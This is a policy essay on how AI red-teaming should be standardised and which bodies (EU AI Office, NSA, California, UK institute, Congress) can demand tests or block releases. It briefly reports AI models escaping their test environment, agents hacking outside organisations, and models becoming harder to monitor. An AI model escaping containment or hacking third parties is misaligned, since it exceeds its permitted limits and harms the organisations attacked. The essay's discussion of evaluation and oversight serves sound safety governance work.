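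| METR | Example framework (draft) | 2025 | No common list | Says when to begin tests | Those of an imaginary developer |

None of these documents sets a minimum effort for each attack family. A team could not have learned from them that five hours was too short for the better defended of the two systems the UK institute's experts broke.

A power analysis can't fill this gap because it covers only known kinds of failure. Evaluators also have no common procedure for testing a model after a repair. The nearest equivalent is the network's separate set for final results, but it protects against overfitted prompts, not against overfitted repairs as held-out attacks do. None of the texts in the table limits the total chance of wrongly passing a model that gets several attempts.

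The last gap is that the guidance doesn't connect results to decisions. NIST and the network explain how to measure but leave companies to decide which measurements matter. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same guidance, get the same score, and give opposite advice about release.

### From a published method to a formal standard

A method usually begins as one organisation's document. NIST, for example, publishes a draft, collects comments for about 60 days and revises it. For a method to become an international standard, a national body or the relevant ISO/IEC committee has to propose the project. If the committee's members approve, a group of experts writes a draft, and national bodies comment on it and then vote on a nearly final version over 12 weeks. At least two thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.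 Getting from proposal to publication usually takes about three years.

Three years is about eight times as long as the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Even the earlier stages are slow compared with model releases. The network's guidance still cited the draft of AI 800-2 in July, more than three months after comments closed, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

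ISO and IEC can shorten the process by publishing a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, or by letting approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly for a vote. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, used the second route for a standard on listing the components of software, published in 2021. It now hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. That could save time once a standard exists, but people must still agree on the standard's content first.

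A better answer to the delay is to put only the slow-changing parts into the formal standard. It could require every evaluator to state the claim, list the attack families tested, name the stopping rule, withhold some attacks from the engineers and report the total error across rounds, none of which depends on the latest model. A smaller body could revise the list of attacks and the minimum hours every few months. The UK institute's two biology tests show how much the necessary effort can change in six months, so a minimum fixed for three years could soon be far too low.

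### Leaving the task to industry

Developers know their models best, can test a draft method on unreleased systems, and can adopt it the next day. But they also have a reason to prefer methods their models already pass. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks.

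As a remedy, OpenAI proposed on September 21, 2026 that the United States lead work on global standards through CAISI, the network of institutes and national industry bodies. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three areas the standards could cover: measuring how much AI research is automated, deciding which automated research needs immediate human review, and classifying and reporting incidents. Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI says they would not be licences or "mandatory prerelease review".

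The three areas are worth standardising, especially incident reports, which companies now write in different ways. But the areas don't include a minimum set of attacks or a level of risk at which work must stop. Twelve days earlier, Lehane had called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which is much stronger than the later proposal's trigger for human review. OpenAI returned to the subject on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which it calls a starting point for shared safety standards.

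OpenAI has several interests in the outcome. Common standards would spare it from preparing different tests for each country, and standards without licences would leave it in control of its release dates. Lehane hopes that OpenAI's scheme for reporting misalignment will inform federal rules. If it does, rivals would have to adapt to a system that OpenAI already uses. The first goal listed in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, so OpenAI would also be helping to decide how its main project is measured.

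These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and some of OpenAI's other positions would burden the company itself. Lehane also wants mandatory federal safety rules for the few laboratories building the most capable systems but not for startups, which is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match its expertise and access.

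A company's call for standards is best judged by whether the company would accept a standard that its next model might fail. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), analysts writing for the Brookings Institution took a similar view of an earlier industry offer, which they wanted the G7 governments to accept only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

### Government laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute says the state should run its own tests partly because government evaluators can use intelligence about real attackers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says the institutes combine technical staff with a government's ability to bring people together. The paper compares three possible groups for working on standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a group that adds China, and a globally inclusive one. The present network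 is closest to the first, so developers in China would have to follow standards that their government did not help write.

Government laboratories have interests too. CAISI's mandate is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Other countries have reason to check whether a method CAISI proposes is the best one or just the most convenient for American companies.

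Outside partners can also bring commercial interests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks meant to help government agencies. Its maker, Scale AI, sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. These ties don't show that the benchmark is biased, but agencies should have someone without them check the questions.

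Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it depends on developers' goodwill for access. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to publish a method that those developers would find too demanding. The institute's own incident in July also showed that a government laboratory can run an unsafe test.

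### Independent evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for private auditors with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would choose the measures and criteria themselves instead of confirming the company's choices. An audit would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, which would suit models that change every few weeks. To protect independence, they propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies.

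One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first is the best current practice, and the second relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good independent audit has to take some of the company's information on trust.

Auditors who depend on fees from developers also have a reason to use mild methods. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from such a system, so the proposal for an outside check on auditors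 is especially welcome.

The strongest arrangement would divide the work among governments, independent evaluators and developers. Governments should set the thresholds and the minimum testing effort, because those determine how much risk the public bears. Independent evaluators are better placed to write the attack procedures and keep them current, since they test models from several companies. Developers should supply transcripts and point out errors in the drafts, but should not vote on the thresholds for their own models.

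## Who can require tests or act on their results

Governments need some power over developers to hold them to a threshold. A government body may be able to demand a test, examine the model, judge the result or stop a release, but few can do all four. A regulator that can't examine the model has to rely on the developer's account of what the tests found, and one that can't stop a release has to persuade the developer to act.

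| Body (December 2026) | Can it demand a test? | Can it see the model? | Can it judge the result? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes | Yes, including the weights | Yes, but mostly against criteria that developers write | Yes, within the EU |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | No | For up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Yes, for cyber only, with a secret threshold | The order gives it no such power |
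| California | No, but developers must report on their own tests | No | It can check developers' statements | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | If the developer agrees | Yes, but its findings don't bind anyone | No |

### The duty to test under the AI Act

Of the bodies in the table, only the European Commission can enforce a law that requires developers to attack their own models. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, the developer must conduct and document adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these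 models.

The wording assumes that standardised protocols exist, but no published guidance specifies how long experts should attack a biology filter. A developer could therefore run a short test and still argue that it followed the state of the art. A harmonised European standard could settle the question, because companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the law. Until there is one, developers can rely on the Code of Practice or show the Commission that another method is adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories and calls Meta the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

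The Code specifies when to test again and requires developers to define levels of systemic risk, justify the level they will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" or the developer searched early but found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

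The developer still chooses the acceptable risk and decides when its testing is finished. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that companies present such decisions as technical when they are partly value judgements. One example is OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes in some capability tests. The choice reflects a view that missing a dangerous ability is worse than overstating one, but the system card presents it like any other detail of method.

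Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Companies would explain their decision at each point, and the Office could compare them. If four companies counted refusals as successes and a fifth counted them as failures, the difference would be easy to see. The list would not tell companies which choice to make, since fixed standards might soon be out of date. The main weakness of this approach is that a developer could stop a biology test after five hours and still meet the requirement by disclosing it.

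### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It usually starts by demanding documents. If these don't show whether the developer complied, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, also lets independent experts do the testing. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. Under *Article 93*, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

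*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. This access would let its testers evaluate capabilities on a version without safeguards and evaluate the safeguards on the finished product.

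The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the testers' activity. Without logs, the developer can't train on the testers' prompts, so the Commission can keep its attacks held out indefinitely.

The Commission may have trouble finding independent testers. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to attack frontier models have probably worked for the companies that build them, so a strict reading of this rule could leave few candidates.

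In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, but a dangerous test result isn't an infringement in itself. Suppose the Office's experts find a universal jailbreak within a day, but the developer met its own criteria for acceptable risk. To use its emergency power, the Commission would have to argue that the criteria, or the tests behind them, were inadequate. A published minimum for testing effort would make this much easier to prove. The Commission could still request safeguards without proving an infringement, but only after completing its evaluation.

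### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to September 1. The questions covered security, access for independent testers, and monitoring after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

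By then, the Commission also had incidents to investigate. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that a report from OpenAI was missing about an incident in May, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

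In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

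All of these steps were requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

The slow start doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Officials say they want a "constructive dialogue" with AI developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

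The AI Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Models that are still in testing

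The incidents of 2026 mostly happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover models that a developer hasn't released. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development.

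But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Using the Office's powers on unreleased models therefore raises "complex interpretive questions".

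The Hugging Face breach is the hardest case for the Commission, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so there would be nothing to recall from the market. The Commission is in a stronger position when a model under development is later released, because it can ask whether the developer assessed the risks in time. It could also examine the developer's other models and its general safety practices.

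Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until the company fixes the problem. Such limits would address the test environment, which stays in use after the company retires the model.

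### The classified threshold in the United States

The American approach relies on cooperation. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models exceed the threshold for "covered frontier models".

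Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together. The order explicitly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or government approval before release.

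Thirty days allows at most one round of testing. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would take up nearly the whole period. If the NSA found a serious weakness in the fourth week, it would have no time to check the fix unless the developer agreed to wait.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House official's statement that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. The order contains no public definition of a covered model, and the tests deal only with hacking. A model would not be covered for being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

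The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a risk: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The report also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but it doesn't name the legal basis. The government may therefore have more leverage in practice than the order gives it, though developers can't easily predict when officials will use that leverage.

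### Whether the threshold should be secret

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the test is flawed, no qualified outsider would be able to notice. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

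Under the proposal, the assessors would be independent of the companies but only partly independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. The check would be stronger if another body, such as NIST, selected the assessors.

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Publishing them would let developers train for the test, and might reveal weaknesses in systems the government uses or what its intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. The exact threshold could also be worth hiding, because a developer that knew it might adjust a model to score just below it.

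None of these reasons requires the whole procedure to be secret. The NSA could publish the kinds of attack it tests, the number of runs, the token budget, and whether it follows a "shown to exceed" or a "cannot rule out" rule. Outsiders could then find basic mistakes, such as a budget too small for the model to finish the task. Assessors with security clearance could check the rest.

A false alarm does little harm while crossing the threshold leads only to a voluntary review. If officials began to use the same label as grounds for suspending access to models, false alarms would do much more harm, and developers would have a stronger claim to see the criteria.

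### What California and New York make developers publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

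SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The single-incident rule leaves out harm spread over many small attacks, such as the extra phishing losses that Anterola and colleagues estimated.

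New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, assessed California's approach in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the approach trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that can supply evidence for later laws. It says California still needs more capacity for evaluations, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that improves itself. Two of Ziosi's 12 co-authors have since moved to Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services respectively, both of which have a direct interest in the law.

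The law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises 40 hours of expert red teaming violates its framework if it stops after 30, but a violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate testing". Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed the frameworks must be among the questions California still has to settle. If the state required each framework to include stopping rules and numerical thresholds, it could hold companies to them without choosing the numbers itself.

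### The bills before Congress

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it adds | What the regulator could fix |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Whether to block a particular model |
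| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The conditions for approval, and so in effect a threshold |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some unintended actions by models | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to giving the regulator all four powers in the first table. A regulator that has to approve each model needs a rule for refusing approval, and developers would soon ask to see that rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model without first telling the developer what would count as too dangerous. That would let officials respond to new risks, but it would leave developers unsure how much testing was enough.

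Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act draft includes a power aimed at the pace of AI progress. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the fastest-advancing models could be several generations ahead by then.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on September 24. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year would cost at most about $91 million, far less than the largest possible EU fine for a company of Alphabet's size.

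None of these proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The sponsors may therefore find more support when they reintroduce their bills, but the bills would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

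### British access and Chinese plans

The UK institute has some of the most experienced testers of any government, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model. It didn't get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Martino Lena notes that only a few days later, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic made both decisions itself, and neither gave the institute any rights.

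Later in September, the institute also missed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed Politico's report when Kelly's article appeared.

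If the report is accurate, the institute depends on the US government's permission as well as the developers' goodwill. It can still attack the public version after release, as any customer can. But it would have to do so without the developer's help or a version with the safeguards removed, so its capability tests would be weaker. Any weakness it found would already be present in a model the public was using.

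China may eventually have stronger powers over its AI developers. ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* that the country's economic planning agency announced on November 3 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement doesn't specify which attacks those standards would include or what result would stop a release.

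### One weak test under four systems

Suppose an American company tests its chatbot's biology safeguards for five hours and finds no universal jailbreak, though a stronger team would have found one in seven hours. The company plans to release the model worldwide, and in its published framework it promises only "expert red teaming".

In the EU, the AI Office could demand the test records and notice the five-hour limit. It could then have its own experts attack the model for 40 hours with logging turned off. Once they found the jailbreak, the Commission could request better safeguards and, if necessary, withdrawal from the EU market. This depends on the Office choosing this company from more than 30 and finding available experts.

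The NSA would have no reason under the executive order to look for the jailbreak, because its test covers hacking. California could check whether the company had published its framework and followed it, but five hours with an expert would arguably satisfy the framework's promise. The UK institute might well find the jailbreak if the company gave it access. It could then tell the company and advise a delay, but the company could release the model anyway.

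### Which body could set the rules

The European Commission is the most realistic body to set the rules for now, because it already has the legal power and can put them in the Code. The next revision of the Code could require a list of attack families, a minimum effort for each, and a stopping rule written before the test. The UK institute and its international partners know more about attacks, so the Commission should ask them to draft the list and update it every few months.

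The Commission could also begin with a single company. Christoph explains that when the AI Office discusses a systemic risk with a developer, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. A developer might commit to 40 hours of expert testing for each relevant attack family, and not to release the model while a universal jailbreak still works. These commitments wouldn't bind other companies, but they would make a five-hour test harder to defend.

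Setting thresholds is harder. The Commission can reject a company's criteria for acceptable risk, but it has no agreed number to replace them with, particularly for biology. The NSA has a threshold for cyber, but it can't require developers to take the test, and its secrecy prevents others from using the same threshold. A US regulator with the powers in the MONITOR Act could set public thresholds for most of the leading developers, which are American. Until Congress creates one, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer can still release it everywhere else.

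The Commission should therefore start by requiring a minimum amount of testing. Developers can report how many attempts they made on each attack family and how much time and money they spent, and the AI Office can check those figures with far fewer people than it would need to repeat every test. If a developer's report showed that it had fallen short, the Commission would also have the evidence of an infringement that it needs to act before a release.
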